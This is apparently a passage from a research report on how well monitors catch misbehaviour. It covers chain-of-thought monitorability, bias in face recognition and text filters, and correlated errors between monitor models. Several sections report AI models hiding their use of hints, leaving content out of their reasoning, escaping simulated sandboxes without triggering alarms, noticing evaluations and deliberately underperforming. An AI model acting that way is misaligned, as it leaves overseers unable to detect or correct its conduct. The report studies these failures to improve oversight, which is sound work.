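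A poor result on Scruples could also have several causes. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on the monitored model as well as the monitor. The model may not write down why it agreed with the user, or may do so in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. Some of OpenAI's other experiments suggest that missing evidence is a common problem. When the researchers asked models a follow-up question about what they had done and let the monitor read the new reasoning, the monitor did better. The improvement was greatest for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. Giving the monitor just the follow-up answer helped less.

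Developers can change how long a model reasons. OpenAI's models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, so a task that looks hard for the monitor at one reasoning length may be easy at another. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. The drawback is the extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Noise also dominated some of the individual test items, so Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

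In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tests, with separate results for each task. They compared eight methods of analysing a model's reasoning. Four were versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor that read the text, three were probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity), and one was a simple classifier based on how often words appeared. On seven of the tasks, they scored every method with the same product of two rates that OpenAI used, and no method was best on all seven.

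In one task, the monitor read part of Qwen3-32B's chain of thought and predicted whether the model would finish reasoning within the next 100 tokens (short pieces of text). To get reliable answers, Ivanova and colleagues had the model continue from the same point 50 times and kept only the cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, so that a method couldn't succeed just by predicting that long reasoning was nearly over.

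The model was about to stop in half of the cases. The yes-or-no version of the monitor output "yes" every time when given labelled examples, and 97% of the time without them. A safety monitor that always output "yes" would catch every misbehaviour but also flag every harmless case. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most monitors erred in the opposite direction on sycophancy.

A different threshold would not have helped much. The versions that gave a score from 0 to 100 ranked a true "yes" above a true "no" only 60% to 62% of the time on the mathematics puzzles Ivanova and colleagues had tuned them for. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the probes achieved more than 90%, even after training on other kinds of problem. So the information was available to the probes, but the monitor couldn't get it from the text.

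Language-model monitors did better on other tasks, and on some they were competitive with the other methods or ahead of them. On six of the nine tasks, though, the best of the other methods beat the best language-model monitor. On a task about recognising unusual answers, most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41, little better than chance. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the signal in that task may be subtle or almost absent.

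These differences between individual tasks can't show how common hard tasks are, because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 fell short. Several of the tasks also don't involve misbehaviour, such as the one about a model finishing its reasoning. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a shorter version of the work with five tasks, states that current language models have saturated the existing monitoring benchmarks. A monitor might therefore score very well on those benchmarks and very badly on these tasks.

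### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Some tasks are so demanding that a model can't do them without working through the steps in writing. A monitor that reads the chain of thought should detect misbehaviour more easily in such tasks. Emmons and colleagues had found support for this idea in Google's Gemini models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested it on 11 models from six families.

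The models answered multiple-choice science questions that they could usually get right. Dhoot then added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint gave the wrong answer's letter in the data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a calculation that the model had to do to find the letter. Another language model read each model's reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the hint or worked through the calculation.

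Every model sometimes followed simple hints without admitting it. GPT-5.5 did so 38 percentage points more often than it picked the same wrong answer without a hint, while the difference was 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b. Chance is very unlikely to produce so wide a gap between models, even with only 60 questions per model. With complex hints, the largest difference for any model was 5 points, and models that used the hint tended to do the calculation openly.

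Dhoot does not settle whether the models couldn't work out the complex hints or were less inclined to act on them. The second explanation seems more likely, since nearly all the models decoded such hints correctly when they could reason in writing.

Whether a model needs written reasoning depends on both the model and the task. Dhoot measured this need as the model's accuracy when it could reason first minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately.

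| Type of complex hint | Models that needed written reasoning | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b | Almost all the others |
| Multiplying large numbers | Most of the models | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |

A developer therefore can't draw up one list of tasks that force every model to show its reasoning. Large multiplications would be on the list for most of these models but not for Claude Opus 4.8. In the crossed experiment described earlier, this difference would appear as an effect of the combination of task and monitored model. A developer who tested only one monitored model would mistake it for a property of the task.

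However, a model that can conceal its use of a hint doesn't always do so. In every pairing of model and complex hint that Dhoot tested, the model concealed its use of the hint at most 30% of the time, and the rate had little or no relation to whether the model needed to write the calculation down. Dhoot suspects that this openness comes from training and warns that it could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors.

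Models are also becoming able to do harder tasks without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by UK AISI, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models UK AISI had tested was about six minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when UK AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If models ever did this without being told to, monitors might do worst on tasks that need little reasoning. UK AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

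OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines where these abilities come from. It found that models become better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can make it better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, as can training on text that other models generated.

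A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning did not seem to make its models much harder to monitor. The two results are compatible. The earlier work measured how well monitors did during two training runs, and OpenAI had said that much larger runs might have a different effect. The later work measured two abilities that would help a model hide its reasoning. A model that can control its reasoning may still leave it readable, and OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

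### Differences between monitored models

Since UK AISI warned in May 2026 that AI systems might become harder to oversee, Taylor and colleagues have tracked how easily monitors can catch new models. In one experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can reach and do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports these results for the sandbox with the weakest protection.

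| Monitored model | Attempts that escaped without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |
| DERWENT, a code name for an undisclosed developer's model | 32% |
| Earlier models | Under 15% |

UK AISI excluded runs in which the model refused to try. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs (45% of the remaining 36%) ended in an escape without an alarm. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither figure estimates what the released model would do.

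The 45% isn't quite a miss rate either, because an attempt counts only if the model escapes without triggering an alarm. Suppose an older model escapes in 30% of attempts and a newer one in 90%, and the monitor misses half of each model's escapes. The older model would score 15% and the newer one 45%, even though the monitor caught the same share of escapes by both. The real gap may arise partly because the newer model evades the monitor better and partly because it is better at escaping.

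The monitor also did much better in some settings than in others, catching almost all the attempts that required the most complex actions. One possible reason is that escapes with more steps give the monitor more chances to detect them. If each step had an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the monitor would catch a one-step escape 20% of the time and a ten-step escape 89% of the time. If so, the attempts that are hardest for the agent would be the easiest to detect. These are differences between groups of attempts, so they don't show whether some escapes are consistently harder to catch than others of the same complexity.

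AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, and developers have found that it differs between models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技.

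Comparisons between models are harder to interpret if the models react differently to being watched. In one of UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them about a monitor. A miss rate measured in a test may therefore differ from the rate in ordinary use, and the size of the difference may vary by model.

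Some misbehaviour may be hard to detect because any one example of it looks innocent. Suppose a model deliberately does worse work on one kind of project, completing 10% of its tasks when it could complete 15%. In a single trajectory, the model may simply appear to have tried and failed, and the gap shows only when someone compares many runs. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time could therefore miss this misbehaviour much more often than it misses open misbehaviour by another model.

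### How often each model misbehaves

A monitor with a high miss rate for one model may still let little misbehaviour through, if that model rarely misbehaves. Dhoot's results show why the miss rate and the rate of misbehaviour need separate measurements. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more than any other model but was about average in concealing them. GPT-5.5 followed hints only moderately often but concealed them the most.

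The share of runs with undetected misbehaviour is the product of the two rates:

undetected misbehaviour = misbehaviour rate × miss rate.

In a hypothetical example, four models cheat at very different rates, and the monitor misses 5% of the cheating by each.

| Monitored model | Runs with cheating | Runs with undetected cheating, if the miss rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1% | 0.05% |
| Model T | 4% | 0.2% |
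| Model U | 8% | 0.4% |
| Model V | 60% | 3% |

Differences in the miss rate hardly affect how the models at the two extremes rank. Even a monitor that missed all of Model S's cheating would let it through in only 1% of runs, a third of the figure for Model V. The miss rate matters more for the two models in the middle. If the monitor missed 10% of cheating by Model T and 5% by Model U, undetected cheating would be equally common with both.

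A monitor's flags are less often right when misbehaviour is rare. If this monitor wrongly flags 2% of acceptable runs by every model, about 99% of its flags on Model V would be right, but only about 32% of its flags on Model S. Reviewers might also conclude that the monitor works badly on Model S, although its miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same for both models.

A model's misbehaviour rate is itself an average. If a developer tested Model S in 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each, its 1% rate could mean it cheated in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Suppose the monitor misses 50% of cheating in that scenario and about 3% in each of the others, which still averages 5%. Undetected cheating would then occur in 0.5% of runs, ten times the figure in the table. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the model doesn't tend to cheat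 more, or less, in scenarios where the monitor is weak.

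## Do monitors fail unevenly across users?

A monitor may flag one user's request to an AI system and pass another user's request for the same thing in a different dialect. Studies of systems that screen text have found such differences between groups of users. The best measurements, though, come from face recognition, where testers have millions of photographs and know who is in each one.

### Groups in face recognition

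A face recognition system can fail to recognise the right person, or it can mistake one person for another, which is called a false match. When a phone checks its owner's face, a false match is a false accept because it lets the wrong person in. In a police search, as in the border check described earlier, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person, so it corresponds to a wrongful flag in AI monitoring.

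Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for NIST. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US police mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. They compared groups at a single threshold, because nearly all real systems apply the same threshold to everyone. Most academic studies had instead fixed the false match rate and reported only how often systems failed to recognise people, which hides any differences in false matches.

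False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of failing to recognise the right person usually varied by a factor of less than three. In good-quality immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, so the cause is probably the training data rather than the faces themselves.

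Failures to recognise the right person depended more on the photographs. In mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, these failures were most common among Asian and American Indian people. In the lower-quality border photographs, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

An overall error rate may be a poor guide to the rate for a particular group. In a more recent example, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a face recognition algorithm with a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times as high. Both rates are above the overall one, probably because it includes many pairs of people who differ in sex, age or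 origin and so look less alike. The algorithm dates from March 2023, according to Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, and newer ones may do better.

Even a tiny false match rate matters when a system compares each photograph with a whole database. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, it can expect five false alarms a day.

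The make-up of the database also affects the gap between groups. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. But the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a false match, so the gap per comparison was closer to 60-fold. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women.

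The size of the reported gap also depends on how finely testers divide people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares the worst and best false match rates among 50 groups, from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. Comparing only men and women would usually give a much smaller ratio for the same algorithm.

### What the overall figure hid in UK police searches

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm they use. The test involved 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

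In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table gives the share of these searches that produced a false match. The last row comes from 3,513 other searches, in which the volunteer was in the database.

| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
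| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Right person not returned (all) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and almost zero for white people. Black women made up 15% of the volunteers but accounted for roughly 55% of the false matches, assuming everyone had about the same number of searches.

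Whether a higher threshold makes the system fairer depends on the measure. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates for Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio between those rates grows from about 5 to about 100.

At a threshold of 0.90, the system made no false matches, but it failed to return the right person in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. A group can therefore have a high rate of false matches at one threshold and a high rate of missed matches at another.

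The group with the highest error rate does not always suffer the most errors. In a police facial recognition search, a false match affects someone in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph. Each group's share of false matches therefore depends on whom the police search for. When all groups were searched for equally often at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory weighted the searches by arrest numbers instead, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%.

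### Dialects, languages and identities in text screening

An AI monitor that reads users' messages is more like a filter for abusive text than a face recognition system, and research has found that such filters treat dialects differently. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem was how people had labelled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets.

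Error rates can differ between native and non-native speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on English essays written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers, but few of those by American schoolchildren. Such detectors often treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people tend to use a smaller vocabulary in a second language, which makes their wording more predictable.

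More recent systems still show differences between dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. The model wrongly flagged more of the African American English posts at every threshold except the extremes, so no practical single threshold would have closed the gap.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) covers both kinds of error, in filters that screen prompts for image generators. The audit compared prompts in five English dialects with standard English:

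- NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often, so speakers of that dialect would get many more wrongful flags.
- LatentGuard flagged toxic prompts in African American English 19 points more often, which on its own means fewer misses.
- OMod flagged toxic dialect prompts about 2 points less often, so it missed slightly more.

The auditors concluded that unusual spelling alone did not explain why the filter did worse on dialects. They tested this by adding typing errors that changed the prompts by a comparable amount. The gap also varied by dialect and was almost zero for Indian English.

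Monitors may miss more harm in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gave misinformation prompts to ShieldGemma-27B, a guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The model flagged 6% of the prompts in English, 4% in Arabic and French, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. It missed at least 94% in each of these languages, so its weakness on misinformation mattered far more than the language. A monitor that flags almost nothing in Igbo is also unlikely to interrupt an innocent Igbo speaker. The people most exposed to its misses are those who read misinformation in Igbo, and they may never have used the AI system.

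Identity terms can cause errors too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes research from 2018 showing that a classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse if the term appears too often in abusive training examples. The classifier could then wrongly flag someone who mentions their own religion or sexuality.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares how often seven filters and guardrails flag sentences about different gender identities and regions of the world. Flag rates are easier to collect than error rates because nobody has to decide which flags were right. But flag rates can differ between groups even if the monitor makes no mistakes. If 4% of the sentences about one group and 2% of those about another are abusive, a perfect monitor will flag sentences about the first group twice as often.

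### More wrongful flags, more misses, or both

Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores for acceptable and harmful messages follow two bell curves of equal width. In English, the monitor's threshold wrongly flags 2% of acceptable messages and misses 10% of harmful ones. The monitor applies the same threshold to three other hypothetical languages, where the curves are centered on different scores.

| Language | Compared with scores in English | Wrongful flag rate | Miss rate |
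|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 2% | 10% |
| P | All scores one standard deviation higher | 15% | 1% |
| Q | All scores one standard deviation lower | 0.1% | 39% |
| R | Acceptable messages one standard deviation higher, harmful ones one lower | 15% | 39% |

Languages P and Q resemble the phantom and chameleon tasks described earlier, so a different threshold for each language would restore the English error rates. The monitor understands R less well. Raising the threshold until the monitor flagged only 2% of acceptable messages in R would increase the miss rate to 76%.

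A monitor may wrongly flag one group of users more often than others because its threshold is too strict for that group, or because it is worse at telling harmful use from harmless use there. Readers can't tell which from a study that reports only wrongful flags. A study that reports only misses is ambiguous too, because a high miss rate can come from a threshold that is too lenient or from a less accurate monitor. The developer needs both rates to know whether a new threshold would help or the monitor itself has to improve.

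### Repeated flags on one user

A wrongful flag may delay a user by only a few seconds, but people who use an AI system every day have many messages checked. Someone who sends 200 acceptable messages can expect one wrongful flag if the monitor flags 0.5% of such messages, and ten if it flags 5%.

The difference grows if the developer acts on accounts as well as on messages. Suppose it restricts any account with at least five flags in 200 messages, and each message has an independent chance of a wrongful flag. If that chance is 0.5%, about one innocent user in 280 would be restricted. At 5%, 97% of innocent users would be. A tenfold increase in the wrongful flag rate makes a restriction more than 270 times as likely.

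Police searches involve the same repetition, because each search compares one photograph with everyone in the database. At 25,000 searches a month, a person whose custody photograph falsely matches one search in a million would come up about once every three years, while a person whose photograph falsely matches one in 10,000 would come up two or three times a month.

Wrongful flags can also distort the developer's figures. Users who keep getting interrupted by a monitor may write less or leave. Their messages then make up a smaller share of the total, and the average wrongful flag rate falls even though the monitor has not improved.

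### Individuals within a group

A group average can hide differences between individuals, just as an overall average can hide differences between groups. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of acceptable messages in some language. If every user has that rate, 97% of them will reach the limit of five flags in 200 messages. If instead 10% of users have a rate of 41%, because of their work or writing style, and everyone else has a rate of 1%, the average is still 5%, but only about 15% of users will reach the limit.

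When the average is low, concentrating wrongful flags on a few users can instead increase the number who reach the limit. If all users have a wrongful flag rate of 0.5%, about 0.35% of them will reach the limit. If 1% of users have a rate of 40% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, the average is almost the same, but about 1% of users will reach the limit, nearly three times as many. These users would be the monitor's goats, and comparing error rates across languages would not find them.

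False matches in the UK police test seem to cluster on particular people. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If 60 women each had about ten independent searches and the same chance of a false match, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. It would be about 2.6 points if, for example, the system falsely matched 12 of the women in half of their searches and never falsely matched the other 48.

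This is an inference from one published number. One close lookalike in the database, such as the relatives Dunstone and Yager mention, would be enough to make a woman match in repeated searches.

The text studies described above compare groups of messages or prompts. They don't follow individual users over time, so they can't show whether the same people are repeatedly flagged by mistake. Developers could find out by linking messages to accounts, but someone would have to check which flags were wrong.

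### Remedies and their costs

NIST advises setting a single threshold for everyone, strict enough for the group with the most false matches. UK police tried something similar. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

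That fall probably overstates the loss of useful leads. In the laboratory test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. So either many of the matches that disappeared were false, or real police photographs are much worse than the volunteers'. Raising an AI monitor's threshold for everyone to protect one group would similarly cause it to miss more misbehaviour in every group.

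Separate thresholds avoid that drawback, but the system has to know which group a user belongs to. NIST notes that a face recognition system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. A monitor can easily identify a message's language, but guessing a user's dialect or ethnicity is less reliable and more intrusive. Separate thresholds also mean treating two messages with the same score differently. Supporters can reply that the same score is weaker evidence of harm in a language where the monitor scores every message higher.

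As with individual thresholds, attackers might exploit leniency, here by switching to a language with a higher threshold. Switching to language P would give them no advantage over English, because the higher threshold would raise its miss rate only to the English level of 10%. In language R, 76% of their harmful messages would get past the monitor. Labelled examples may also be scarce in a language with few users.

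Better training could reduce both errors at once, as some face recognition developers have managed to do. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the planned replacement for the police algorithm made no errors of either kind on the same volunteers, over a range of thresholds. At a lower threshold, where the overall false match rate was 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. Most of the test photographs were good quality, so the algorithm may perform worse on blurred street footage.

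Fixing the bias mainly takes time and money. The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the replacement in early 2026, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias. For text, more data may not help if the labels are biased, because the model will learn the bias. *Not Safe for All* suggests a cheaper approach for image generators. Several filters use the same component to turn text into numbers, so correcting how it handles dialects could improve all of them.

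Human review can catch wrongful flags without any change to the monitor. The Home Office relies on it and requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to check each potential match. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Grother says software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, rushed or looking at people from an unfamiliar group. People who review text can share the monitor's bias. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Review also takes staff time, and reviewers would have about seven times as many wrongful flags to check per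 message in language P as in English. If reviewers see only what the monitor flags, they can't catch the harm it misses in languages like Q.

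## Do different monitors miss the same cases?

A developer whose monitor misses 2% of misbehaviour might add a second monitor that also misses 2%, and review anything that either one flags. Together, the monitors will miss 0.04% of misbehaviour (2% of 2%) only if the second does as well as usual on the acts that the first one misses.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose the first monitor misses misbehaviour in task *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the second with probability *qᵢ*, and that within a task their errors are independent. Both then miss an act in that task with probability *pᵢqᵢ*. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

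joint miss rate = *p̄q̄* + cov(*p*, *q*),

where *p̄* and *q̄* are the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other.

Take two monitors like the earlier monitor B, each of which misses 0.1% of misbehaviour in 95% of tasks and 38.1% in the other 5%. If their hard tasks are the same, the joint miss rate is

(0.95 × 0.001²) + (0.05 × 0.381²) ≈ 0.73%.

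| Hard tasks of the two monitors | Joint miss rate | Compared with multiplying the averages |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.73% | About 18 times as high |
| Unrelated, so they overlap only by chance | 0.04% | The same |
| Entirely different | 0.004% | About a tenth |

Even when the same tasks are hard for both monitors, the second catches almost two thirds of what the first misses. But this assumes that their errors are independent within each task. If both monitors always missed the same acts, perhaps because neither had access to the relevant evidence, the pair would miss 2% and the second monitor would add nothing.

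Software engineers encountered this problem when they began running two or more separately written programs side by side, so that one might work when another failed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled the joint failures of such programs in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that the model gives each input a difficulty, the probability that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. Even if the programming teams never communicate, their programs will tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which leads to the covariance formula above. The covariance can be negative in theory, as in the last row of the table, but Littlewood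 and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions, which needed two correct answers to succeed, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions. But some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so a particular combination was not guaranteed to help.

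A less accurate candidate can be the better second monitor. Suppose a developer already uses monitor B, which misses 2% of misbehaviour on average, and considers adding one that misses 5% in every task. The joint miss rate would be 2% × 5% = 0.1%. It would be about seven times as high with a second monitor that misses only 2% on average but has the same hard tasks as B.

A second monitor also adds wrongful flags, just as separate checks for each kind of misbehaviour would. The developer should therefore compare the pair with a single monitor whose threshold is set to give the same rate of wrongful flags.

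### Sixteen models on the same trajectories

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) compares 16 language models as monitors of coding agents. Apollo started with real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each one. The five kinds of failure were exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broader group of safety and security problems. A filter then removed implausible sessions, leaving 2,904.

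Each monitor read a whole trajectory and scored its severity from 1 to 10, using a rubric for one kind of failure. Apollo didn't tell the monitor what the specific failure was, where it was or how severe it was meant to be. Apollo compared the monitors' scores with reference scores from several models, which were told about the inserted failure and which scored each trajectory, then reviewed and corrected the scores.

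The models often disagreed about severity. In one trajectory, an agent that was supposed only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to real data that were hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, but tokens of that type are public anyway.

| | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
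| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a developer flagged scores of 7 or more, only GPT-5.5 of these four would catch the production run, and it would also wrongly flag the token case. The average score from Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 6 for the production run and 3.7 for the token case, so using the average would miss the real failure but avoid the wrongful flag. Flagging whenever any of the three gave a score of 7 or more would catch the failure but also wrongly flag the token case.

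To see whether models made the same errors, Apollo Research subtracted each model's scores from the reference scores and correlated these residuals between models. The correlations reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. The trajectory rankings from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also correlated more strongly with each other (0.93) than any model's ranking did with the reference (at most 0.90).

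The correlation between two models' residuals doesn't measure how often both miss the same trajectory. If both models score severe failures too low, their residuals will be correlated even if no particular trajectory misleads both of them. Claude models did tend to give low scores. A lower threshold could correct for that, but it would not help with a trajectory that both models scored as harmless.

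Averaging scores from different models consistently worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs average out a model's randomness but not its bias, whereas the biases of different models partly cancel. Two cheap models together often did better than one run of an expensive model. The best combinations of two and three models all mixed providers, but they raised the correlation with the reference ranking only slightly, from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.91 for two models and 0.92 for three. Apollo chose and scored these combinations on the same data, so even these gains are probably overestimates.

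Each model's rank correlation with the reference also varied by kind of failure, differing by up to about 0.15 between the five kinds. Nearly every model did relatively well on unauthorised deletions, while most did worst on ignored instructions. This pattern holds across three providers, so some kinds of misbehaviour may be harder for language models in general to judge. The reference scores may also be less reliable for ignored instructions, since people can disagree about what an instruction implied.

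Apollo's main caveat is that language models produced the reference scores. Its researchers adjusted the scoring process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 trajectories they checked by hand, but a monitor still scores well by agreeing with the reference scores where they are wrong. A bias shared by every model, including those that produced the reference scores, would not show up in the results. By contrast, mistakes in the reference scores make monitors look more similar than they are, because each mistake enters every monitor's residuals. Such mistakes affect all providers, so they can't easily explain why Claude and GPT models formed family groups and Gemini models did not.

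### Errors that cross company lines

Other researchers have tested whether language models err together when they act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two answers. They usually report the correlation between two judges' errors, *r*. If two monitors each have a miss rate of *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then

joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

For the two monitors with the same hard tasks, *r* is 0.35.

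Errors by judges from different companies can be more correlated than that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, though average accuracy was only 71%. If two monitors each had a 2% miss rate and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, the pair would miss 1.1%, so the second monitor would catch less than half of what the first one missed.

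Adding more judges of the same sort helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel of *n* judges is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

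Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on this dataset, and less accurate on two others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still did better than every individual judge.

Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed more often, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. This measure can't be applied directly to monitors that answer yes or no, because two such monitors always give the same answer when both are wrong.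 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and also works for yes-or-no answers. If monitors follow this trend, upgrading both monitors in a pair would lower each one's miss rate, but the second would catch a smaller share of what the first missed.

One response is to pair a leading model with a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. But the small models made so many errors that they often failed on the same cases anyway. Based on the average figures, when one leading model was wrong, a leading model from another company was also wrong about half the time, and a small model about 43% of the time. In a majority vote, the three leading models were right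 on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

### Leniency towards related models

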